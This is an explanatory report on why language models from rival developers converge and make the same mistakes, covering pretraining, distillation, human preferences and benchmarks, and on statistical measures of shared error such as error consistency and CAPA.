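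Language models are pretrained to predict text, whether or not the text is true. If 70% of the passages that answer some question repeat a myth, a perfect predictor assigns the myth a probability of 70%. Two such models that always gave their most likely answer would both repeat the myth every time.

Models may behave alike even when they are trained on different text. Michaelov and colleagues studied models trained on two different collections of English text and found that they learned in a similar order. Three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' word probabilities: how common a word is, how often it follows the words just before it, and how close its meaning is to that of the rest of the passage. Any two large collections of English are probably similar in these respects.

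### What fine-tuning adds to a base model

Researchers can identify more precisely when the similarity arises by comparing versions of one model from successive stages of training. The companies with the best closed models don't release these versions, so the studies use open families such as OLMo and Tülu. Parikh gave the 96 prompts to three of these models at each stage and counted how often they gave the 105-model panel's most common answer.

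| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the largest difference in all three. Part of the jump came from the models learning to answer questions at all, so Parikh also examined their probabilities directly. The base models already ranked the panel's favourite first among its top answers (usually about six per category) in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Fine-tuning did not raise that share, so it seems mostly to have made an existing tendency more consistent.

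Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, reached a similar conclusion by trying to train a model to use new metaphors. They fine-tuned a Llama base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the topics they would test. Asked for a metaphor about time, the model usually compared it to a river. They then added one metaphor for each topic to the training data. When the added metaphors used the images the model already produced most often, those images appeared in 48% to 92% of its answers, depending on the topic. When the added metaphors compared the topics to food, the model did not adopt them. After training on a metaphor that likened time to a sandwich, it still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

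Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but can't introduce it. This conclusion is too strong, because the model learned the food metaphor for time when they repeated it five to seven times. Parikh also found a habit that appeared only after fine-tuning. When asked to pick any word, the larger OLMo base model never chose "serendipity" in 199 attempts, but it chose that word 14% of the time after supervised fine-tuning.

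Fortier and colleagues mostly compared a model's answers with one another, but one test compared models from rival developers. They gave the base versions of Llama, OLMo and Qwen an opening in the style of a helpful assistant. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge, though each most often compared nostalgia to something different. At least some of the similarity between rivals therefore exists before fine-tuning. It could still come partly from other models, since the web now contains many chatbots' answers.

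A shared base model doesn't guarantee similar behaviour either. DeepSeek's v3-0324 and v3.2 descend from the same base, but Parikh found that their most frequent answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories, and that v3.2 was the third most unusual model in the panel. In an older experiment, *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) adapted a foundation model to several tasks and got the most uniform results when it left the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) unchanged. Yet changing fewer than one parameter in a thousand gave about as much variety as retraining them all. A regulator therefore can't assume that two products built on the same base model will fail together.

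### Training on other models' outputs

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on answers from another, the teacher. The developer needs only the answers, so it can use a competitor's model as the teacher without seeing inside it.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Look the Same*, provide the clearest demonstration that training one model on another's outputs makes the two alike. They recorded Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 handling customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight booking, and fine-tuned a model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 200 of the recordings. They then compared the models' optional steps, such as checking a booking's details before cancelling it, and the order in which the models worked. They excluded steps that every successful model took, such as the cancellation itself, because the task requires them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the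 fine-tuned model's similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to a DeepSeek model it had not been trained on fell from 0.64 to 0.59. General improvement would probably have brought it closer to both.

The same measure can only raise suspicions about models whose training history is unknown. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 on optional steps slightly more closely than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 did. Moonshot may have trained Kimi on Claude's answers, or the two companies may have used similar data from elsewhere. The shared habits also did not clearly lead to shared failures. On tasks that both models in a pair failed, Kimi's choice of optional steps was closer to GPT-5's than to Claude's.

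*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) concluded that most models it tested showed a high degree of distillation, with Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao among the exceptions. It inferred this indirectly, from how similar the models' answers were and whether trick prompts could make a model give inconsistent accounts of its identity.

How a developer distils matters too. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares two versions of OLMo 3 that went through the same training stages with different data. The version that learned from two teacher models lost 62% of the base model's variety of meaning during supervised fine-tuning. The other, which drew on more sources, lost 38% at that stage and another 23% in preference training, so the two ended up with similarly little variety. This may explain why researchers disagree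 about which stage causes the loss. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training reduced it. Both studies measure variety within a single model, though, and a model with little variety doesn't necessarily resemble its rivals.

Training a model on the outputs of more teacher models helps only if the teachers differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) warns that leading models often answer open-ended questions so similarly that a developer may get much less variety from using several of them than it expects.

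Distillation can also happen by accident, when people publish one model's answers online and another company collects them as training data. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* found both benefits and harms from this exchange. "Serendipity" may have spread to OLMo similarly. The word appears in only 395 of OLMo's 2.15 million supervised fine-tuning examples, but some of those examples include an imaginary random-word tool, which returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. Parikh treats this as a correlation, and nobody has retrained the model without those examples to see whether the habit disappears.

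### Human preferences

Companies also pay people to compare pairs of answers, and train the model to give more answers like the ones those people chose. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes evidence that these annotators tend to choose text that base models already assign high probability, even when both answers are equally correct, which researchers call typicality bias. Collecting more ratings doesn't remove the bias, because the annotators do prefer familiar text. Two companies could therefore hire different annotators and still push their models toward the same kind of text. The effect might be stronger if they hired through the same contractor, but none of these studies compares models that share annotators with models that don't.

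Preference training moved the open models in Parikh's table much less than supervised fine-tuning did. It brought the two OLMo models slightly closer to the panel and moved Tülu slightly further away. Closed models may undergo much more preference training, so the effect on them could be larger.

Developers sometimes use a language model in place of human annotators. For example, a GPT model judged the comparisons behind some of OLMo's preference data. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) summarises earlier findings suggesting that model judges favour text they can easily predict, and answers from models related to them by training data or ancestry. If several developers used the same judge, its biases could spread to all their models, but it is not known whether this has happened among the leading companies.

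### Benchmarks and default settings

Developers compare their models on the same public benchmarks, which gives them a reason to train for the same skills. They may also train on the same questions. Karouzos and colleagues compared 15 sets of test questions with OLMo's later training data. They found overlaps of 7% to 30% for six of the sets and traced these to sources shared by the tests and the training data. Other developers who use those sources could teach their models the same worked answers.

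The closest thing to an experiment on tuning is a comparison of OLMo versions that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The versions rewarded for writing working code kept 88% of the base model's variety, while the one rewarded for following instructions kept 99%. A narrower goal seems to leave less variety within a model. To show that benchmarks make rival models alike, researchers would need to tune two different models to the same benchmark and two others to separate benchmarks, then compare how similar each pair became.

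Multiple-choice tests can also make models seem to share gaps in knowledge when they don't. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern stayed with the letters, and it depended mostly on one small model.

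Some of the similarity depends on settings that a company can change after training. Parikh tested 25 models whose reasoning step can be turned on or off, and 22 gave more conventional answers with it on.

### Do capable models learn the same picture of the world?

A more ambitious explanation is that models become alike because they all learn about the same reality. A model turns each input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a long list of numbers called a representation. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis and expected it to apply even when one model learns from pictures and another from text.

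Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual measures exaggerate the convergence. Larger networks represent each input with a longer list of numbers, which can make unrelated representations look similar. They also have more layers, and researchers often report only the best match between a layer in one network and a layer in the other. If each network has 30 layers, that is the best of 900 comparisons. To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs, so that one network's representation of a dog might be compared with the other's representation of a bridge. They then counted only similarity above the level found in the shuffled pairs.

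After this correction, most of the apparent overall convergence disappeared. The networks still agreed about which inputs were close neighbours, but not about how far apart they were. With n inputs in total, two unrelated networks will agree by chance on a fraction k/(n − 1) of an input's k nearest neighbours. For 10 neighbours among 1,000 inputs, that is about 1%, and it doesn't grow with the size of the network.

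Researchers still dispute what this agreement means. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures that survived the correction also compare different things from those that failed it. Another critique found that the overlap between neighbours falls sharply when researchers use more inputs. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes this at least partly to a stricter test, since the ten nearest neighbours among a million inputs are much closer together than the ten nearest among a thousand. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that similar internal structures don't establish that two networks represent the same reality.

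Even if the hypothesis is right, it explains only why models agree on correct answers, which is harmless. A question usually has several wrong answers, and learning the truth does not lead two models to choose the same one. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors. Better models may reproduce both the facts and the myths in their training text more faithfully, or they may no longer make careless mistakes and fail mainly on questions that mislead everyone.

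Karouzos and colleagues found a similar pattern within single models. They asked each OLMo model questions designed around popular misconceptions, repeating each question 16 times and taking the most frequent answer. This was less accurate than asking once, because the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

The cause of a shared error also affects who can fix it. A developer can replace a teacher model or collect new ratings, but it can't change what the web contains. When models are closed, outsiders often can't tell which remedy applies. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the software company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed. They knew of no publicly stated link between the two models, and outsiders can't establish whether one exists without the companies' training records.

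## How is it measured whether models make the same mistakes?

Researchers can measure shared errors without knowing how developers trained the models. They give the models the same questions, mark the answers and count how often the models get the same question wrong. Deciding how many shared errors to expect by chance is harder.

Suppose models A and B answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. A gets 200 wrong and B gets 150 wrong. They are both wrong on 90 questions, and on 54 of those they choose the same wrong option.

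| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| A wrong | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

If the models' errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.2 × 0.15 = 3% of the questions, or 30. They are actually both wrong on 90, three times as many.

Several measures can be computed from these counts. In the formulas below, a = 0.2 is A's error rate and b = 0.15 is B's. Both models are wrong on a share j = 0.09 of the questions, and they give the same wrong answer on a share s = 0.054.

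| Measure | Formula | Example | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 1 − a − b + j + s | 79.4% | 69% |
| Joint failure rate | j | 9% | 3% |
| Agreement when both are wrong | s / j | 60% | 33% |
| Phi | (j − ab) / √[a(1 − a)b(1 − b)] | 0.42 | 0 |
| Error consistency (Cohen's kappa) | (c − e) / (1 − e) | 0.41 | 0 |
| CAPA without answer probabilities | (r − t) / (1 − t) | 0.34 | 0 |

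For error consistency, c = 0.83 is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and e = (1 − a)(1 − b) + ab = 0.71 is its chance value. For CAPA, r = 0.794 is the raw agreement, and t = (1 − a)(1 − b) + ab/3 = 0.69 is its chance value. The term ab is divided by three on the assumption that independent models choose among the three wrong options at random.

### Simple counts

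Raw agreement is the easiest measure to calculate because it doesn't require an answer key. But it mostly reflects accuracy, since accurate models often agree because they are both right.

The joint failure rate matters most to someone who uses one model to check another, because it shows how often both get the same question wrong. It doesn't show whether their errors are correlated, because two independent models that are each wrong on 30% of questions would still both be wrong on 9% of them.

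Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. This measure excludes questions that both models get right and distinguishes shared mistakes from different mistakes on the same question. The rate expected by chance depends on the number of answer options. For a test whose questions had between 3 and 10 options, they averaged 1/(number of options − 1) over all the questions and got 0.127.

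This measure does not show how often the models fail together. A pair that shares 5 errors in 1,000 questions and a pair that shares 90 could both score 60%.

The chance value is also too low if some wrong options are more attractive than others. Suppose that on every question, three-quarters of wrong answers go to one option and an eighth go to each of the other two. Two independent models would then give the same wrong answer on 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 59% of the questions they both get wrong, almost the same as in the example. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) proposes a statistical model that estimates how attractive each option is, separately from any preference for options in certain positions. But correcting for attractiveness could hide what researchers are looking for, because models may all choose the same wrong option due to a weakness they share.

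### Phi and error consistency

Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient, calculated on scores of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Error consistency is the share of possible agreement beyond chance that the models reach. In the example, chance accounts for 0.71, which leaves 0.29, and the models reach 0.12 of that.

Both measures depend on j − ab, the rate of shared errors minus the rate expected by chance, and they are equal when the models have the same accuracy.

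*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced error consistency to compare image-recognition networks with people. The networks' errors resembled one another more than people's errors did, although the people were more accurate. Geirhos and colleagues warn that two systems can make similar errors without working in the same way.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa in terms of hypothetical copying, where one model copies some of its results from the other and answers the remaining questions independently. If the two models are equally accurate, kappa is the share of results it would have to copy to produce the observed overlap. If their accuracies differ, the share depends on which model copies. In the example, B would have to copy A's result on 37.5% of the questions and be wrong on 12% of the rest, while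 A would have to copy B's result on 47%. Because the copying is hypothetical, a high kappa isn't evidence that either company copied the other.

Differences in accuracy also limit how high phi and kappa can go. Even if A had missed every question that B missed, phi would be only 0.84 and kappa 0.83, because A would still have made 50 errors that B didn't. If one model makes no errors, kappa is zero however many the other makes. A low kappa between a strong model and a weak one therefore doesn't show that they have different weaknesses.

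Neither phi nor kappa depends on which wrong option the models choose, so both would have the same values if A and B had chosen different wrong options on all 90 questions.

### The CAPA measure

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) designed a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) to fix this problem. Unlike error consistency, CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

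The first step is to find the probability that the two models would give the same answer to a question if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. This means multiplying the models' probabilities for each option and adding up the products. The observed agreement is the average over all N questions:

c_obs = (1/N) Σ_x Σ_i p_A(i, x) p_B(i, x)

Here p_A(i, x) is the probability that A gives to option i of question x. The chance agreement uses P_A and P_B, the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option:

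c_exp = P_A P_B + (1 − P_A)(1 − P_B) × average of 1/(m_x − 1)

where m_x is the number of options in question x. As with error consistency, the final score is the share of possible agreement beyond chance:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Goel and colleagues illustrate this with two questions that each have two options. One model gives the first option probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 on the two questions, and the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The first option is correct only on the first question, so both models get the first question right and the second wrong, and their error consistency is 1, the maximum. But c_obs is 0.61 and c_exp is 0.505, so CAPA is only 0.21, because neither model is certain and answers drawn at random from their probabilities would often differ.

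Many companies don't reveal their models' probabilities, so a researcher can instead assign a probability of 1 to the option the model chose and 0 to the others, which gives the version in the table. When a question has only two options, this version is the same as error consistency. For questions without listed options, Goel and colleagues assume that two independent models have zero chance of giving the same wrong answer.

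Of the measures that Goel and colleagues compared, only CAPA adjusts for accuracy, distinguishes between different mistakes and uses probabilities. But very different patterns of error can produce the same score. In the example, the version without probabilities depends only on the number of shared errors plus the number of identical ones, which is 90 + 54 = 144. The score would still be 0.34 if A and B shared 72 errors and always chose the same wrong option, or if they shared 144 errors and never chose the same wrong option. A report that gives a CAPA score should therefore also give both counts.

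Using probabilities can also mislead. Suppose two identical models give the right answer a probability of 70% on every two-option question. Both c_obs and c_exp are 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so CAPA is zero. That is reasonable if the models sample their answers from these probabilities, but if they always give their most likely answer, they agree every time.

### Numerical ratings

Some models give ratings instead of choosing options, for example when they score job applicants. Kim and colleagues compared such models by their residuals. A residual is the model's rating minus a human's rating of the same item. If a person gives an applicant 6 and the models give 8 and 7, the residuals are +2 and +1. The measure is the correlation between the two models' residuals over all the items:

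r = Σ(u − ū)(v − v̄) / √[Σ(u − ū)² Σ(v − v̄)²]

where u and v are the models' residuals on an item, and ū and v̄ are their averages.

Calculating the correlation between two models' residuals involves subtracting each model's average residual, which removes any constant bias. If both models rate every applicant two points too high, they share a serious error that the correlation doesn't reflect. Studies should therefore report the average residuals alongside the correlation.

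Mistakes by the human rater cause the opposite problem, because they enter both residuals. Suppose the models' errors are independent of each other and of the human's, and all three are equally large on average. Half the variation in each residual then comes from the human, and the residuals have a correlation of 0.5 even though the models' errors are unrelated. Averaging several people's ratings reduces this effect, provided those people don't share prejudices.

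Some tasks also produce larger deviations than others in every model. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models' deviation scores on 62 tasks. Among what it calls ceiling models, the average correlation was 0.90. It was still 0.84 after the analysis controlled for each question's average deviation, so the questions themselves explained little of the similarity among these models.

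### Questions that are hard for every model

The chance values in the table, except the 33% for agreement when both models are wrong, assume that a model is equally likely to miss any question. In practice, some questions are harder than others, and this alone can make independent models miss the same questions.

Suppose that 333 of the 1,000 questions are hard, and that all of A's and B's errors are on those questions. A is then wrong on about 60% of the hard questions and B on about 45%. If their errors are independent within this group, they should share about 90 errors (333 × 0.60 × 0.45). They do share 90, so the surplus of 60 disappears and kappa within the group is almost exactly zero.

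If there are several levels of difficulty, the expected number of shared errors is the sum over the levels:

expected shared errors = Σ n_g a_g b_g

where n_g is the number of questions at level g, and a_g and b_g are the models' error rates at that level.

Difficulty does not explain why the models choose the same wrong option on 54 of their 90 shared errors, compared with the 30 expected from random choice. Within the hard group, CAPA is about 0.10, lower than 0.34 but not zero. The remaining similarity could come from a plausible wrong option, a bias toward certain answer letters or a myth that both models learned.

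The result depends heavily on who decides which questions are hard, and how. Suppose a researcher defines a hard question as one that model A or model B got wrong. There are 260 of these. If A's 200 errors and B's 150 were independent within that group, the models would share 200 × 150 / 260 ≈ 115 errors. They share only 90, so their errors seem to overlap less than expected by chance. This happens because the definition excludes every question that both models got right.

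A better method is to judge difficulty from other models' answers. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) tested four models and scored each question's difficulty for one model by how many of the other three answered it correctly. To compare two models, a researcher would score difficulty using only the remaining models' answers.

Using other models' accuracy to measure difficulty doesn't fully solve the problem, because a question may look hard only because the other models share the same blind spot. That study treats correlations of 0.40 to 0.52 between models' results on individual questions as support for the method, but correlated errors would produce the same figures. A more elaborate method, item response theory, estimates every question's difficulty and every model's ability from the same answers, and Jo and colleagues proved that a flexible enough baseline can make any pattern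 of agreement look independent. Information from outside the models, such as how often human experts get a question right, can help to distinguish hard questions from shared blind spots.

### Faults in the test

A faulty test, such as one with a wrong answer key, can make models seem to share errors when they don't. If two perfect models took a test with wrong keys for 10 of its 1,000 questions, both would lose marks on the same 10 questions, with the same answers. Phi, kappa and CAPA would all be 1.

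In the running example, suppose the answer key is wrong on 30 questions and both models gave the true answer to each. All 30 were therefore counted among the 90 shared errors and the 54 identical ones. After the researcher corrects the key, A has 170 errors and B has 120. They share 60, of which 24 are identical. Agreement when both are wrong falls from 60% to 40%, kappa falls to 0.32 and CAPA to 0.22. Errors in the key for 3% of the questions had produced most of the models' apparent tendency to choose the same wrong option.

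When the answer key is wrong, more accurate models are more likely to give the true answer, so wrong keys make good models look especially alike. This could explain part of Kim and colleagues' finding that the errors of accurate models were more similar. A wrong key can also hide a shared error if both models choose the option it wrongly marks as correct.

Leaked test questions can make independent errors look correlated. Suppose that both models saw 500 of the 1,000 questions in training, with the answers, and get them all right. On the other 500, they err independently at rates of 40% and 30%. Their overall error rates are still 20% and 15%, which would predict 30 shared errors, but they share 500 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 60 because the leak made half the test artificially easy. If the leaked pages contained wrong answers, both models might repeat those answers on the test, but that would be little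 evidence of how they behave on new questions.

Ambiguous questions can lead two models to make identical errors. Suppose that 40 questions each have two defensible answers, but the answer key accepts only one. Even if each model chooses between the two at random, both will be marked wrong on about 10 of the 40, and they will have given the same answer each time. If both models prefer the more common reading of each question and the question writer meant the other, both may be marked wrong on all 40.

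### How to carry out an assessment

The first step is to choose the models and the questions. The models should be the versions people actually use for the task, and the questions should resemble that task. For example, a bank that wants to know whether its fraud detectors fail together should test them on payments. Geirhos and colleagues point out that every system must also judge exactly the same items. Researchers comparing error overlap in two languages therefore need matched translations, because separate tests may differ in subject and difficulty.

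Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 items and an accuracy of around 75%, and no higher than 90%. This can conflict with the need for realistic items, since a model may be right 99% of the time in ordinary use. Two such models would make only 10 errors each on 1,000 questions, and each shared error would raise kappa by about 0.1. The researcher then needs many more questions or a harder set, and results from the harder set may not apply to everyday work.

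Next, people who know the subject should check the answer key without seeing the models' answers. They should check the questions that most models missed, where errors in the key tend to be more common, and a random sample of the rest. If they check only the shared errors, their corrections can only make the models look less similar.

The researcher then fixes the prompts, the sampling settings and the rules for marking. All models should get the same instructions, unless the aim is to compare finished products that come with their own. The marking rules should cover replies that the marking program can't read. In Ali's experiment with 24 models, 1.3% of replies were unreadable, but they affected 217 of the 500 questions, and one of the remaining signs of shared error disappeared when Ali dropped those questions.

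Ali also recommends repeating each question with the options moved to different letters, and counting it as correct only if the model gets it right every time. With four options and four rotations, a model that guesses with a fixed preference for certain letters has at most a 1 in 256 chance of passing.

Models often answer differently when asked the same question twice, so researchers should repeat the runs. Repetition separates questions that a model always misses from those it misses occasionally. It also shows how closely a model agrees with itself, which gives a baseline for judging its agreement with a rival. Each answer needs its own random seed, the number that starts the program's random choices. Ali found that when all the questions in a run shared a seed or a set of worked examples, a single model's errors clustered in ways unrelated to its knowledge.

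Researchers should choose their baselines before they see the results, since otherwise they can pick the one that gives the answer they expected. A sensible set would include one baseline based on accuracy alone, one that accounts for difficulty, and one that accounts for tempting wrong options. Jo and colleagues advise comparing the conclusions under all the reasonable baselines and investigating any differences.

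Researchers then estimate the uncertainty by resampling the questions, which is called bootstrapping. A program draws 1,000 questions at random from the original 1,000, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps both models' answers to each question together and recalculates the measure. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form an interval. In the running example, the interval would be about 0.34 to 0.49 for kappa and about 50% to 70% for how often the models agree when both are wrong.

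These intervals are often wide enough to change a conclusion. Klein and colleagues calculated them for an earlier comparison of 52 image-recognition models with people, and found that every model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. Testing many pairs of models also produces false positives. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so even if all the models were independent, a test at the usual 5% level would flag about nine or ten pairs by chance.

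Resampling items captures only the uncertainty that comes from which items were chosen. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026), which used 10,000 resamples, notes that its intervals leave out variation in training and changes to the service, and that duplicate texts weaken the assumption that items are independent. The intervals also don't account for wrong answer keys, because the program resamples them along with everything else.

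Finally, the report should give the number of questions that all the models get wrong as well as the number for each pair, because the pairwise numbers don't determine it. If a third model, C, is wrong on 200 questions and shares 90 errors with A and 60 with B, all three models might fail together on 60 questions or on none. If the models' errors were independent, given only their accuracy, the expected number would be 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.15 × 0.2 = 6. Goel and colleagues' version of CAPA for larger groups doesn't distinguish these cases, because it averages over pairs.

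*Monoculture Robust Learning* calls it a conjunctive error when every model fails on the same item. If k models are trained with the same method on independent data, and each has a probability q of failing on a particular item, they all fail with probability q^k. For five models, this is 0.001% when q is 10% but 59% when q is 90%, so a few very hard questions can produce nearly all the shared failures. A list of the questions that every model missed, with each model's answer, would let other researchers check the answer keys and look for a common cause.

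## How often do rival companies' models make the same mistakes?

When two companies' models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 40% of the time on one large test and 60% on another. Both rates are much higher than random guessing would produce. Newer models also often fail together in tests. Researchers disagree about how much of this overlap remains once they account for some questions being hard for every model.

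### The largest study

The 40% and 60% figures come from Kim and colleagues, who took most of their data from two leaderboards, which are public rankings of models by test score. Hugging Face's leaderboard supplied 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford's leaderboard, Helm, supplied 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions with four options. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well each of 60 résumés suited each of 30 job descriptions. For comparison, the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs themselves.

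On the Hugging Face questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% for random choice. On Helm the figure was 60%, compared with 33%. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than random choice would predict.

Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a pair of models raises their agreement when the other characteristics stay the same. The top row of the table gives the estimate for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and the other rows show what changes it. For the résumés, the figures are correlations between the models' deviations from the human ratings, and accuracy is how closely a model's ratings follow the human ones.

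| | Hugging Face | Helm | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different companies, average accuracy | 39.8% | 60.2% | 0.65 |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Same architecture | +7.6 points | Not tested | Not tested |
| Both models more accurate by one standard deviation | +5.0 points | +13.6 points | +0.09 |

On Helm, two models from rival companies agreed on their errors almost as often as two models from one company. A customer who got a second opinion from another company's model therefore gained little independence, at least on these questions. The models' accuracy mattered much more to how often their errors agreed than whether they came from the same company.

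Some of the 7.6 points associated with shared architecture probably come from common ancestry rather than the design of the network. On Hugging Face, "same architecture" means that two models belong to the same design family, such as Llama or Qwen2, and many of the 349 models were individuals' adaptations of the same few released models. Helm is the better guide to rival companies because its 71 models came from 15 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

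The estimates are less certain than they look. The Hugging Face regression treats 60,726 pairs as separate observations, but they all come from 349 models, so one unusual model affects 348 pairs. The human raters' mistakes also account for part of the résumé correlation of 0.65.

The newest models in the study date from late 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, is from October), and the companies have replaced them several times since. The study is strong evidence that rival models shared errors two years ago, but newer tests are needed to tell whether they still do.

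### Do better models share more mistakes?

In all three sets of data, Kim and colleagues found that models make more similar errors as they improve, though the pattern on Hugging Face is weaker than it first appears. If this pattern holds, the problem will grow as people rely on models more.

Kim and colleagues estimate that two Hugging Face models that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on 44.8% of the questions they both miss. The figure is 39.4% for two models that are both one standard deviation less accurate than average, and 37.6% for a strong model paired with a weak one. Part of the pattern, then, is that models of similar accuracy agree more often, whether they are strong or weak. Another of their measures counts how often two models give the same answer when at least one is wrong. On that measure, the rate for Hugging Face models is about 26% for both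 strong pairs and weak pairs. On Helm, strong pairs agree more often than weak pairs, at about 32% compared with 23%.

Goel and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing models of similar accuracy. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and calculated how similar each model's mistakes were to those of the others in its group. They left out pairs from the same developer, since one model might be a copy or continuation of the other. Similarity, as measured by CAPA, rose strongly with accuracy in two collections of test questions, and also within individual subjects.

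Goel and colleagues concluded that question difficulty was not a significant cause of the trend, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. They also found that the trend was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and that switching to Mamba networks might not be enough to make models differ. These findings are preliminary and cover openly released models from 2024 and earlier, and difficulty plays a much larger role in a later analysis.

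### Tests of newer models

The broadest recent test is Chen's (2026) *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, which covered 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to small models that anyone can download. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). In further tests, every model failed the same 7.9% of programming tasks and 12.7% of graduate-level science questions.

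If 67 independent models each missed half the problems, the chance of all of them missing the same one would be less than one in a hundred billion billion. Because some problems are harder than others, this comparison is unfair, so Chen also calculated how many joint failures to expect from the correlations between pairs of models' errors. This calculation predicted that all the models would fail on about 2% of the mathematics problems, but the actual rate was roughly two and a half times as high. Chen attributes the difference to all the models failing some problems for a common reason, which comparing pairs cannot reveal.

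Faulty grading could also account for some of these joint failures. Chen had already regraded everything after finding that an earlier version of the grading program misstated one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points. With only 17 joint failures, a few grading errors would noticeably change the result. Sampling error alone leaves a range of 3.0% to 8.1%.

The rate of joint failure also depends on the question format. The 12.7% comes from science questions that Chen asked without answer options. The multiple-choice version of the same questions produced fewer joint failures, probably because at least one of dozens of models is likely to pick the right option from a short list by luck. Leaderboards built on multiple-choice questions may therefore understate how often every model lacks the answer. However, five language models graded the open answers, and their shared errors could affect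 the 12.7% figure.

Chen also compared pairs within a smaller group of 15 models from nine providers. As on Helm, errors were only slightly less correlated between models from different providers than between models from the same one. On a mixture of tests, the correlation averaged 0.53 for pairs from the same provider and 0.46 for pairs from different providers. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

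Even when changing provider reduces the correlation, it may not prevent many joint failures. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked 15 downloadable models from five families whether statements were true. They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to estimate whether a statement is true. In their written answers, the two models in a pair both accepted 13.3% of the false statements on average. The figure for probes was 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate; their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

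With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

A small calculation shows why the benefit was so slight. Suppose two models each accept 10% of false statements. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 4.2% of the statements. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%, but so does lowering each model's acceptance rate to 8% while the correlation stays at 0.36. A second model's accuracy therefore matters at least as much as who made it. The pairing matters too, since joint errors ranged from 0.5% of false statements for some pairs to 29% for others.

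Some models fail on different tasks. In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, the closely correlated ceiling models had deviation scores above 80% on the five tasks that best separated the models, while another group's scores were below 30%. A user with a model from each group would have had a useful second opinion on those tasks.

There is less evidence about agents. Ganesh and colleagues tested teams of coding agents that used only downloadable models. Chen's tests cover the leading closed models but consist of separate questions and programming tasks. Neither set of tests shows how often agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would fail at the same long assignment.

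### Do the models make the same forecasting errors?

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports some of the highest correlations between the errors of rival companies' models. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of a "yes" outcome for each of 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini.

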